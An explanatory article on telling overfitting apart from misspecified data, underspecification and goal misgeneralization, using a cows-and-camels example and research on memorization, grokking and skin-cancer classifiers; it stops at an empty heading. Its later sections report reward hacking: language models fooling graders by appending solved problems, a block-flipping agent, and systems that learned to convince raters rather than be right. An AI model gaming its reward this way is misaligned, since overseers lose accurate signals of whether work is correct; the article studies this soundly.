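# Telling overfitting apart from misspecified data and wrong-but-consistent generalization

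## What are the failures, and how can they produce the same score?

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. A model with an excellent training score sometimes does badly on new inputs. The best-known explanation is overfitting, in which the model fits its training examples at the expense of accuracy on fresh examples from the same source. The data may also be misspecified, meaning that the function that best fits the examples, labels or rewards is not the one the developers intended. The model may rely on a spurious feature, which predicts the answer in training but not in some situations that matter. The training process may be underspecified, so that it could return many models with equal test scores but different behaviour elsewhere. Or the model may have learned an unintended function that agrees with the intended one on all the training data, which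 is called wrong-but-consistent generalization.

The diagnosis matters because the failures need different fixes. More examples from the same source usually reduce overfitting, but they don't correct the errors of an annotator who mislabels every batch in the same way.

### Fitting, testing and inductive bias

Classification is the simplest setting. A learning algorithm takes a training sample, a finite list of labelled inputs, and returns a classifier, a function that assigns a label to every possible input. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, illustrate this with a shopper who wants to tell good mangoes from bad ones by colour and softness alone. The sample is the mangoes the shopper has already tasted. Each classifier marks off a region of the colour-and-softness square and labels the mangoes inside it good.

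How well a classifier fits the sample is easy to compute:

training error = (training examples labelled wrongly) ÷ (all training examples)

Many algorithms look for the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples, which is called empirical risk minimization. Neural networks usually replace the count of mistakes with a smoother penalty, the loss, and lower its average through many small adjustments to the network's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes). Both methods minimize an average over the examples, and learning a pattern that holds for nine tenths of them accounts for most of the reduction.

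By itself, a low training error is weak evidence that a classifier is good, because the classifier could have memorized the training examples. Developers want a low true error, which is the probability of mislabelling a new example. They cannot compute it because they do not know the full distribution the examples come from, so they score the model on a random part of their data that they kept out of training. This is the same-distribution test, also called an iid or held-out test. The difference between training error and true error is the generalization gap, and overfitting appears as a large gap. A perfect training score does not prove overfitting, though. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) reviews cases of "benign overfitting", in which a model fits every training example, including the noise, and still predicts new ones well.

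The same-distribution test assumes that new examples will be independent draws from the same source as the old ones. A random split guarantees this for the test set but not for the data the model is later used on. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its makers shuffled the digits so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers, but this also discarded evidence about which patterns hold from one writer to the next.

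A distribution shift occurs when the training data differ in distribution from the data the model is later used on. The shift may change how common each class is or what the members of a class look like, and the second kind of change makes a feature spurious. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) splits each input into two parts. A part is a core feature if its probability given the class stays the same from training to testing, and spurious if that probability changes. Suppose 90% of the cows in a training set stand on grass and only 50% do in testing. P(grass | cow) has changed, so the grass is spurious, while the outline of the animal is core. In the tasks the paper studies, the core feature also completely determines the label, so a model that used it alone could label every input correctly.

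A model can learn something other than the intended function partly because the training data alone do not determine which function it learns. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) notes that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the algorithm finds. Whatever makes a training method favor one of them is its inductive bias. This bias includes hard limits on which functions the model can express and softer preferences among those it can. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) illustrates a softer preference by fitting a polynomial with many high-order terms to points on a straight line. The line and countless wiggly curves all pass through every point, but adding a penalty that grows with the order of the term makes training return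 the line.

### Cows and camels

Arjovsky and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a network is trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow photographs show green pastures, and most of the camel photographs show deserts. The network learns to label green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels, so it misclassifies cows photographed at the beach.

Suppose a developer collects 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels, each animal standing on either grass or sand, to train a classifier that recognizes the animal. The classifier could learn a shape rule, which uses the animal's shape and is always right, or a background rule, which labels any animal on grass a cow and any animal on sand a camel. The developer scores the trained model on the 1,000 training photographs, then on new photographs from the same source, labelled by the same procedure, and finally on a balanced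 set, in which half of each kind of animal stands on grass, half on sand, and every label is correct. The background rule scores 50% on the balanced set because the background there carries no information about the animal.

Five versions of the project give these accuracies, in per cent:

| Version | Photographs and labels | What the model does | Training | Same-distribution test | Balanced backgrounds |
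|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lookup table | Labels right | Stores each photograph with its label, guesses on new ones | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 2. Mislabelled set | 900 backgrounds match the animal; the annotator labelled by background, so 100 labels are wrong | Background rule | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 3. Memorized exceptions | Labels right; 900 backgrounds match, 100 do not | Background rule, plus memory of the 100 exceptions | 100 | 90 | 50 |
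| 4. Open choice | Labels right; all 1,000 backgrounds match | Shape rule in some runs, background rule in others | 100 | 100 | 100 or 50 |
| 5. Settled choice | Same as version 4 | Background rule in every run | 100 | 100 | 50 |

The lookup table is a pure case of overfitting. It has memorized particular photographs and learned nothing about cows, so its accuracy collapses on new photographs. A test on held-out photographs from the same distribution is enough to reveal this.

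That test fails completely on the mislabelled set. The annotator never looked at the animals, and so labelled 50 cows on sand as camels and 50 camels on grass as cows. The background rule reproduces all these labels. It also scores 100% on the fresh photographs, because the same annotator labelled those too. A model that recognized animals perfectly would score 90% on both sets and look worse. Training succeeded in finding the best-fitting function, but the developer wanted a different one.

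The same thing happens with rewards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which developers trained AI systems on people's ratings of their answers. The systems got better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but the answers were not right any more often. The report calls this goal misspecification. Specification gaming is scoring well on a flawed reward or instruction in a way its designers did not intend.

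With memorized exceptions, the labels are correct. The background rule alone would get 900 training photographs right, and the model remembers the other 100 individually. Remembering one cow on a beach doesn't help it recognize a different cow on another beach, so it scores 90% on fresh photographs by getting every matching background right and every conflicting one wrong. Despite the respectable average, its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, is zero. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) simulates a problem with these same proportions, 90% matching in training and 50% at test. When each example carried its own noise, which a model can use as a fingerprint, the model memorized the exceptions. Training loss then fell to zero, so nothing pushed the model to learn the core feature, which corresponds to the animal here. Without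 the noise, the model couldn't memorize and eventually learned the core feature. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that in deep networks a small portion of the neurons does this memorizing. Those neurons strongly affect accuracy on the minority examples in training and hardly affect accuracy on the majority.

In the last two versions there are no exceptions to remember, because every cow is on grass and every camel is on sand. The data therefore contain no distinguishing case, meaning an input on which the intended function and its rival give different answers. Both rules score 100% in training and on fresh photographs from the same source. If the training process doesn't strongly favor either one, the result may depend on the random seed, the number that fixed the random choices made during training. One run could produce a classifier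 that works anywhere, and another could produce one that only detects grass.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes underspecification from what it calls structural failure, in which using the misleading feature raises the same-distribution score. Its example is a set of skin photographs in which doctors had drawn ink around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the image does not show, so a model has to use the ink to get the best possible score. Two models trained in the same way should then share the defect. If the pipeline (the model design, data and training procedure together) is instead underspecified, they can score the same on the same-distribution test but behave differently on other data.

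Real runs also split, though seldom as cleanly as 100 or 50. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition model six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings, changing only the seed. On held-out recordings from the same collection, the six models' word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of one another. On Common Voice, a different speech collection, they spanned 8.57 points, and the model that did best on the audiobooks did worst.

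When two rules fit the training data equally well, only the inductive bias determines whether the choice between them is settled or left open. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small fully connected network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners, so location and shape predicted the label equally well. The network learned location. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in an image, could not have taken this shortcut.

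When the model is an agent that acts in an environment, the rule it settles on can be a goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a video game in which the coin that gave the reward was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, agents trained with several different random seeds still dodged the obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Reaching the end was a proxy goal, which matched the intended goal in training but could differ from it later. This is goal misgeneralization, in which the model stays competent in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal. If the agents had got stuck or run into enemies instead, the failure would have been capability misgeneralization, a loss of competence.

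Whether a cow classifier has a goal is debatable. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) accept that it does, in the thin sense that its behaviour is consistent with performing some task. Their examples include a classifier that detected snow instead of wolves. Langosco and colleagues are more cautious, because failures of capability and failures of goal are hard to distinguish in supervised learning. The term "wrong-but-consistent generalization" covers both classifiers and agents without settling whether a classifier has a goal.

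### Why one model can earn several names

The mislabelled set, the settled choice and an unlucky run of the open choice all give 100, 100 and 50. A developer who never builds the balanced test sees only the first two figures, which a flawless model would also score on correctly labelled data. The scores don't show that the mislabelled set has 100 wrong labels, or that a second run of the open choice might have come out well. Even the 50% that nearly every version scores can result from two patterns of error. The lookup table makes its mistakes at random, whereas the background rule is right about every cow on grass and wrong about every cow on sand.

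Geirhos and colleagues sort the failures roughly by the tests a model passes. Of all possible decision rules, some fit the training data; some of those also pass a test on data from the same distribution; and of those, only the intended rule also works on systematically different data. An overfitted rule fails the same-distribution test, while a shortcut, their word for a rule that relies on a spurious feature, passes it but fails when the data change. The scheme is useful, but it assumes correct labels. In the mislabelled set, the intended rule gets 100 training photographs "wrong", so it doesn't count as a rule that fits the training data. The memorized exceptions are also hard to place in the scheme, because whether 90% on the same-distribution test is a pass depends on the threshold chosen.

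These terms describe different kinds of things, so more than one can apply to the same model. Overfitting is a gap between two scores of one model. Misspecification is a mismatch between the data and what the developer wants, and an inspector could find it before anyone trains a model. Underspecification describes a pipeline together with its data. A spurious feature or a wrong goal describes the function that training produced. The model with memorized exceptions relies on a spurious feature and also overfits, with a gap of ten points. The model from the mislabelled set relies on the same spurious feature but has no gap. It is not a case of wrong-but-consistent generalization, because the intended rule disagrees with a tenth of its labels.

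Anyone with the data and the model can estimate a generalization gap, and with enough computing time they can rerun a pipeline and compare the results. But "misspecified" and "spurious" make sense only relative to a purpose, so measurement alone can't establish them. The careless annotator's labels, for example, would have been perfect if the developer had wanted to sort landscapes. Bell and Wang reviewed the machine-learning literature on spurious correlations and found that very few papers relied on the statistical definition, a correlation that is not causal. Researchers instead asked whether a correlation was relevant to the task, whether it generalized, whether a human would use it, or whether it did harm.

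Underspecification and a wrong goal are the easiest pair to confuse because they so often occur together. Underspecification is a condition that can lead to a wrong goal, but doesn't always. In the open choice, some runs learn the shape rule, so nothing goes wrong even though the pipeline is just as underspecified. Shah and colleagues apply the term to feedback that is consistent with several goals. None of that feedback is incorrect, which distinguishes goal misgeneralization from specification gaming. By that standard, the settled choice is also underspecified. On a narrow reading of D'Amour and colleagues it might not be, since the pipeline only ever returns the background rule. But the model could also express the shape rule, which has an identical same-distribution score, and only the inductive bias keeps training from finding it. Agreement between repeated runs is therefore weak evidence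 that the data rule out the alternatives.

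## When does a model memorize, and when is that overfitting?

The lookup table that scored 100% on its training photographs and 50% on fresh ones has a generalization gap of 50 points. The formula is

generalization gap = true error − training error

A perfect training score makes the second term zero but doesn't determine the first. The model could be right about every new example or do no better than random guessing.

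A gap doesn't prove overfitting by itself either. To show that fitting the training examples closely made the model less accurate on new data, a developer has to compare it with a model that fitted them less closely. A neural network that fits every example, including the mislabelled ones, often does no worse than one that doesn't fit some of them, although the long-standing textbook assumption was that it must do worse.

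### Networks that can memorize anything

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave a random label to every training image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. No pattern connected the images to their labels, so a network could fit the labels only by memorizing them. One network, a small version of the Inception design with about 1.6 million parameters (adjustable numbers), fitted 100% of the random labels but scored 9.78% on the test images, which is about chance for ten classes. Trained on the true labels with the same settings, it again scored 100% in training but scored 85.75% on the test images, so the gap between training and test scores was about 14 points instead of 90.

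Memorizing random labels wasn't hard, since training on them took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true ones. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted all the labels, learning whatever pattern remained and memorizing the rest. Test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

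These results ruled out a popular explanation of why networks generalize, that training can effectively reach only simple functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if this were true, training error on the random labels would have been high. Another explanation was regularization, the use of techniques that discourage complicated fits. Zhang and colleagues tested two of them, weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero, and random cropping of the images. Inception's test accuracy was 89.05% with both techniques and 85.75% with neither. The network fitted every training label either way, so the extra accuracy did not come from fitting fewer examples.

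How much a network memorizes depends on its ability to memorize, whether the data contain a pattern, and whether the training method's inductive bias favors that pattern.

### Double descent

Statisticians used to draw test error as a U-shaped curve. As a model gains parameters, its error on fresh examples first falls, because the model can capture more of the pattern, and then rises, because it starts to fit noise. But test error can fall a second time as the model grows past the point where it can fit every training example. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this "double descent" in 2019.

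To see why, suppose a polynomial has exactly as many coefficients as there are data points. Only one such curve passes through all the points, and if they are noisy, it has to swing wildly between them. With many more coefficients, many curves fit the points, and training can find one that swings less. In linear regression, gradient descent started near zero converges to the solution with the smallest coefficients. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the peak in test error in terms of variance, the amount by which the fitted function would change if the developer drew a different training sample. Variance can become very large when the model can only just fit the data, then shrink again as the model grows.

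Overfitting is therefore worst in a model that has barely enough parameters to fit all its training data. Adding data can hurt, as *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) showed, because a model that had parameters to spare may then have barely enough. Label noise makes the peak in test error higher. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) reproduces a common demonstration, in which networks are trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels deliberately made wrong.

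Later work suggests that double descent is less unusual, and matters less in practice, than it first seemed. Wilson traces it back to at least three decades before 2019 and shows it in linear models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that it should not appear under suitable regularization, including early stopping. This may be why studies of how language models improve with size generally don't find it. The second descent also doesn't guarantee that a larger model will do better.

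### When memorizing helps

Double descent shows that memorizing noise can be harmless. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, went further and argued that memorizing can be necessary for the best accuracy. He first defined it for a single training example:

memorization = P(right answer after training with the example) − P(right answer after training without it)

The probabilities are over the random choices made in training. In the cow-and-camel project, the lookup table always labels a photograph correctly if it has stored the label and does so half the time if it hasn't, so each photograph scores 0.5. In the version with memorized exceptions, the 100 exceptions score 1 and the other 900 photographs score 0, for an average of 0.1. These averages match the gaps of 50 and 10 points. Feldman shows that the average score and the gap are always equal when averaged over possible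 training sets. A large gap therefore proves that the model memorized many labels, but it doesn't show whether the memorization did any harm.

His argument starts from the fact that real collections have a long tail. Most cow photographs resemble many others, but some show a rare breed or an odd angle that appears only once in the collection. If such a type makes up about one in *n* of all photographs, where *n* is the size of the training set, then memorizing its single example should help with about one in *n* new photographs. If the example is an oddity that will never recur, memorizing it gains nothing. A learning algorithm that has seen one example of each can't distinguish them, so it does best by memorizing both.

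Feldman calculated how much an algorithm's error rate rises if it doesn't fit examples whose type appears only once in the sample. He assumed 50,000 types whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the second most common type is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on) and a sample of 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their type. The best achievable error rate is about 15%, and an algorithm that doesn't fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

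The same reasoning distinguishes benign from harmful memorization of wrong labels. If an example is the only evidence about its type, and its label is more likely right than wrong, an algorithm should memorize the label, even though some such labels will be wrong. But if a mislabelled cow is among hundreds of similar, correctly labelled cows, the algorithm could have inferred the right label from them, and memorizing the wrong one can be harmful.

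Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They trained 2,000 networks on random 70% portions of ImageNet and compared the networks that had seen a given image with those that had not, because retraining a network many times without each image in turn would have taken millions of runs. About 32% of the images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing all of these from training lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing equally many random images lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is modest, and the memorized set included outliers and labelling errors. But if memorizing these images had been overfitting, removing them should have raised accuracy. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,462 test images, 2.92% of the test set, on which accuracy depended noticeably on particular memorized training images. For 1,298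 of these test images, it depended on just one training image.

Memorized examples may also be useful together. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine rare pieces it memorized separately.

### How much can a model store?

Feldman's definition applies to labels, but a language model can memorize whole passages. It can also produce a passage without having memorized it. A model that correctly states 2 to the power of 100 may have memorized the answer from its training data, or it may have calculated it.

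Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two by measuring compression. A model that gives a text probability *p* can encode it in −log₂ *p* bits, so a text that the model predicts well takes few bits. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the kind of data involved:

unintended memorization = bits needed with the reference model alone − bits needed with both models available

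Suppose encoding a passage takes 200 bits with the reference model and 120 with the trained model. The trained model then holds 80 bits of information about that passage beyond general knowledge, and these count as unintended memorization. Knowledge of how such texts are produced counts as generalization. For example, a reference model that can multiply would also predict the value of 2^100, so a correct answer from the trained model would add little to its unintended memorization.

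Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorize by training it on random data, which contains no patterns to generalize. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of 64 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704. If a trained model lets a sequence be encoded in fewer bits, the model must have memorized the difference. As the datasets grew, the total that a model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter as a 32-bit number instead of a 16-bit one raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These are lower bounds, because training may not find the weights that store the most.

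For a model with a billion parameters, the estimate gives

1,000,000,000 parameters × 3.6 bits = 3.6 billion bits = 450 megabytes

The study used hundreds of transformers with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, but the capacity measurements come from models with at most about 20 million. The 450-megabyte figure for a billion-parameter model is therefore a fifty-fold extrapolation. Even so, if that model were trained on 15 trillion tokens, as was a recent model that Morris and colleagues mention, it would have room for only one bit per 4,200 tokens. It could memorize only a tiny fraction of the text, so it would have to predict most of it from general patterns.

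The small share of training text that a model memorizes is an uneven sample. In a 20-million-parameter model trained on more text than it could memorize, the passages with the rarest words were typically the most memorized. Given a single token, the model could reproduce an entire Japanese sequence from its mostly English training data.

Other experiments have found quite different capacities. Song and Ye (2026) adapted the random-data method in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* and got about 0.8 bits per parameter. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) got 3.95 bits per parameter when they trained all the weights of a small model. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) had transformers memorize random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France" and got just over 2 bits per parameter on their larger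 sets.

| Experiment | Parameters | What counts as stored | Training | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | About 100,000 to 20 million | All 64 tokens of a sequence | 1 million updates | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues | 2.2 million | All 64 tokens of a sequence | 256,000 updates, no weight decay | 3.95 |
| Basareh and colleagues | The smallest model that can store the set | One token per fact | Up to 40,000 passes over the data, weight decay tuned | 2.04 to 2.19 |
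| Song and Ye | About 5,600 to 20,700 | One label per example | Up to 5,000 passes, early stopping, strong weight decay, dropout | 0.785 |

Song and Ye's setup differs from Morris and colleagues' in several ways that should lower the figure. Their networks were tiny. Only each example's label counted, so an example offered at most 6.8 bits to store, but the network still had to tell the random inputs apart. They used weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and these work against memorizing. They stopped training once the loss had gone 100 passes without improving. Number format can't explain the lower figure, because Song and Ye used 32-bit numbers, which raised the estimate in the other study.

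The remaining experiments suggest which differences matter most. Tan and colleagues estimated 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 updates and 3.95 after 256,000, so stopping early lowers the estimate. Basareh and colleagues reached 2 bits even though they counted only one token per fact and used some models about as small as Song and Ye's. They trained for longer and tuned the weight decay, which suggests that regularization and early stopping explain much of the 0.8. None of these experiments changed one difference at a time, so the exact contribution of each is unknown. "Bits per parameter" describes a model together with its training recipe, so the 0.8 is weak evidence about a language model trained in another way.

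### Grokking

A model can also move from memorizing to generalizing during a single training run, long after its training score has stopped changing. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave this delayed generalization its name in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around at 97 as hours do at 12. They gave the network each number as an arbitrary symbol and trained it on half of the division table. Its training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 updates. Its accuracy on the other half improved very little until about 100,000 updates and took close to a million to catch up.

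A developer who tested the network after 10,000 updates would have correctly diagnosed overfitting. That diagnosis applies to a model at one moment in training. In this case, more training on the same data removed the overfitting, but it doesn't always. On one of the formulas that Power and colleagues tried, x³ + xy² + y, the networks never generalized within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of the table.

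One explanation is that the network quickly finds weights that memorize the table, while weights that compute the answer form more slowly. The weights that compute the answer can produce the same outputs at a smaller size, so weight decay gradually favors them. Power and colleagues did find that weight decay greatly reduced the amount of data needed, although the million-update run used none. In a related account, *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) explain that training loss stays low over a wide range of weight sizes but test loss is low only in a narrower one, so a network can fit its training data long before its weights reach the range that generalizes. Using this idea, they induced grokking on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on arithmetic.

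Jeffares and van der Schaar note that demonstrations of grokking outside arithmetic rely on starting with greatly inflated weights, and that attempts to observe ordinary grokking in realistic settings have failed. A developer with a badly overfitted model has little reason to hope that training it a thousand times longer will make it generalize.

Song and Ye found that capacity alone does not explain grokking on modular division. The capacity explanation is that models memorize first if they have room and otherwise have to generalize. Morris and colleagues found something similar on text, where models began to generalize once the dataset exceeded their capacity. They suggest that a model that can't store examples separately has to share information between them. In Song and Ye's setting, half the table for arithmetic modulo 113 holds about 43,000 bits, which would fit in a network of about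 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits per parameter. But across the tables they tried, networks with estimated capacity well above what the table required still generalized immediately.

Speed predicted the outcome better. Song and Ye measured how long each network took to memorize random labels with the same information content as the table, and how long it took to generalize on the real table. Smaller networks generalized faster than they could memorize, so their generalization was not delayed. As networks grew, memorizing time fell more steeply than generalizing time, and grokking began around the size where the two times crossed. Across ten tables, the crossing size had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking began, although grokking began at sizes about 32% smaller. Song and Ye counted even a delay of one pass over the data as grokking, as long as all ten random seeds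 showed a delay.

### What memorization looks like from outside

The plainest sign of overfitting is the generalization gap. A more sensitive sign is that the model predicts its training examples better than comparable new ones, which lets an outsider guess whether a given text was in the training data. Morris and colleagues tested such guesses on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The guesses scored 96 when the model had trained on about 19 million sequences and 55 when it had trained on 171 million, where 50 is chance.

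Recitation is a less reliable sign. In some of their tests, the guesses were nearly always right even though the models could not recite any of the training text. In others, a model completed some training passages word for word, but it completed unseen passages just as often, so its success came from generalization. Models with the same task accuracy can also memorize different amounts. Tan and colleagues taught a model three-digit addition in two ways, by imitating given answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and receives rewards for good ones. At equal accuracy, the model trained by imitation had stored about three times as much information about the particular training examples as the one trained by reinforcement learning.

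Memorizing particular examples helps a model only with those examples and very similar ones. A high score on a same-distribution test must therefore come mostly from a more general rule, unless the test items leaked into the training data. If the model then fails elsewhere, that rule is at fault. Memorization can explain how a model fits random labelling errors, which it has to store one at a time, but not how it reproduces the careless annotator's consistent errors on new photographs. For example, a classifier that labels every new cow on sand a camel can't be relying on memorized labels for those cows, because they weren't in its training data.

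## When is the fault in the data or the reward?

One way to tell whether the data are at fault is to imagine an ideal learner that gets unlimited examples from the same collectors and annotators and always finds the function that makes the fewest errors on them. If it would still learn the wrong function, the data are misspecified, and neither a bigger sample nor a better algorithm would help. If it would learn the intended function, the problem is the real learner or its limited sample, as it was for the lookup table.

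In classification, the ideal learner gives each input the label that most often comes with it:

ideal label for input *x* = the label *y* with the highest P(*y* | *x*)

P(*y* | *x*) is how often the annotators give label *y* to inputs like *x*, whether or not they are right. It is undefined for an input that never occurs. If two functions agree on every input that does occur, even an ideal learner can't choose between them, and the problem is underspecification.

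### Label errors and selection bias

Suppose an annotator can tell cows from camels but presses the wrong key for one photograph in ten, at random. Every kind of cow photograph is then labeled "cow" 90% of the time, so the ideal learner calls it a cow. The learner classifies every photograph correctly, although it scores only 90% on a test set labeled by the same annotator. With two classes, this holds as long as the error rate is below one half for every kind of photograph. If the annotator makes few mistakes overall but mislabels 60% of the calves, the ideal learner will call calves camels. If all the labels are random, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, there is no relationship between photographs and labels to learn.

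Random errors at a modest rate are therefore a problem only for real learners, which may memorize them, but systematic errors mislead the ideal learner too. The careless annotator from the mislabelled set calls every cow on sand a camel, so P(camel | cow on sand) is 1 in the data, and adding more photographs labelled the same way would not correct the error.

Selection bias is harder to classify because every label can be right. It arises when the way developers collect examples makes some more likely to enter the data than others. If the animal is clearly visible in every photograph, its shape determines the label, and an excess of cows on grass doesn't change what the ideal learner does with a cow on sand. But if the developers discard every cow on sand and every camel on grass, a rule based on shape and a rule based on background fit the data equally well.

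The ideal learner goes wrong when the core feature leaves some doubt about the label. Suppose that a tenth of the animals are too far away to identify by shape and that 90% of backgrounds match the animal. The ideal learner uses shape where it can and background for the distant animals, and scores 99% on the same-distribution test. A learner that ignored the background and guessed on the distant animals would score 95%. In a region where 90% of backgrounds conflict with the animal, the ideal learner gets nine in ten of the distant animals wrong and drops to 91%, while the guesser stays at 95%.

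D'Amour and colleagues contrast this structural failure with underspecification. They argue that structural failure explains fewer cases than people tend to assume, because in many perception problems the relevant features determine the label with high certainty. In those problems, a model with the right inductive bias wouldn't lose any same-distribution accuracy.

### Surgical ink

In one example, a classifier is trained to detect skin cancer from photographs in which doctors have drawn ink around suspected cancers. A doctor can feel a lesion as well as see it, so among lesions that look identical in the photographs, the inked ones may be cancerous more often. If they are, the most accurate predictor for photographs from the same distribution must use the ink. But the classifier is supposed to help doctors decide which lesions are suspicious, so in use it would often see lesions that nobody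 has marked yet. Ink could also appear for some other reason, and then it would mislead the classifier.

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues measured how much a neural network classifier approved as a medical device in Europe relied on such markings. The network had been trained on more than 120,000 images. They photographed 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas), first without ink and then with it. They also cropped the images to remove the ink.

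| Images | Benign moles classified correctly | Melanomas detected |
|---|---|---|
| No ink | 84.1% | 95.7% |
| Ink | 45.8% | 100% |
| Ink cropped out | 97.2% | 100% |

Among the 107 moles, false alarms rose from 17 to 58. But the network could still tell the lesions apart. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how reliably a classifier scores melanomas above moles regardless of the cut-off, fell only from 0.969 to 0.922. The ink mostly raised the scores, which put many moles above the cut-off.

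The experiment shows that this network relied on ink, but not that an ideal learner would have relied on it as heavily. The network did best on the cropped images, so the lesions themselves contained nearly all the information it needed, at least for these 130. An ideal learner might have used the ink only to settle doubtful cases. How much it should have relied on the ink depends on how strongly ink correlated with melanoma in the training data, and Winkler and colleagues suggest only that markings may have been more common among the melanomas in those images.

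The same ink can be nearly harmless in another task. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* keeps marked images in its data. All the lesions were melanomas that needed surgery, so a model could not use ink to tell cancerous lesions from benign ones, and the paper calls the ink "probably less of a problem". It also notes a theoretical risk that doctors might mark thicker melanomas differently.

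### Flawed rewards

An ideal learning agent finds the behaviour with the highest average reward in the training environment. If that isn't the behaviour the developers wanted, the reward is flawed. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent turned the block upside down. More training would not have fixed this, because flipping the block was a correct solution to the task as the reward defined it.

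*ScalePRM* (2025) reports two newer examples from training language models on mathematics, with another model grading the solutions. In one, the models learned to append an unrelated problem they had already solved. The grader evaluated the appended problem instead of the real one and gave a perfect score of 1.0, while accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. In the other, the reward was the fraction of steps that were correct, so a solution with four correct steps out of five earned 0.8. Models learned to write the entire solution as one step, which earned 1.0 if the grader accepted it.

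When a grader assigns the training score but test accuracy measures whether answers are correct, a faulty reward can produce a perfect training score and almost no test accuracy, just as overfitting can. To check for overfitting, a developer should apply the same measure to both sets of problems. If the grader also gives high scores to the model's solutions to new problems, the model has learned a way to get high scores without correct answers that generalizes, and the reward is at fault.

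When the grader is itself a trained model, there are two learners to test, the reward model and the agent. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a reward model can go wrong even when people have labelled its training data correctly, and that many reward functions may fit human feedback even with infinite data. The reward model then has underspecified data, while the agent trained on its scores has a flawed reward, so a developer needs to know which learner a diagnosis refers to.

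Random errors can also do more damage in a reward than in classification labels. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) treated one reward model as the truth and trained proxy models on its preferences. It then drew several answers from a language model and kept the one the proxy scored highest. Choosing the maximum favors answers whose scores are too high by mistake, so with enough answers to choose from, the true reward can fall while the proxy's score keeps rising. This happened even without label noise, but adding noise or training the proxy on less data made it worse. An ideal learner would have averaged out the random noise. To that extent the fault lay in the proxy's limited sample, although the developer would have seen only a model that exploited its reward.

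A real agent may also be too weak to find a flaw in the reward that the ideal learner would exploit. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* cites experiments in which more capable agents were more likely to hack their rewards. Good behaviour from a weak agent is therefore poor evidence that the reward is sound.

Developers can look for such flaws directly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a coding model's developers used a judge model to inspect solutions that passed the automatic tests, and gave no reward to those it classed as successful hacks. They also investigated tasks on which every attempt had failed. Such a task might be hard, but its instructions might also be incomplete, its software environment broken or its grading wrong. Some hidden tests might require assumptions that the instructions didn't support. A flawed reward can therefore withhold credit from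 good work as well as give it to bad work, though only the second error looks like cheating.

### Incorrect or underspecified?

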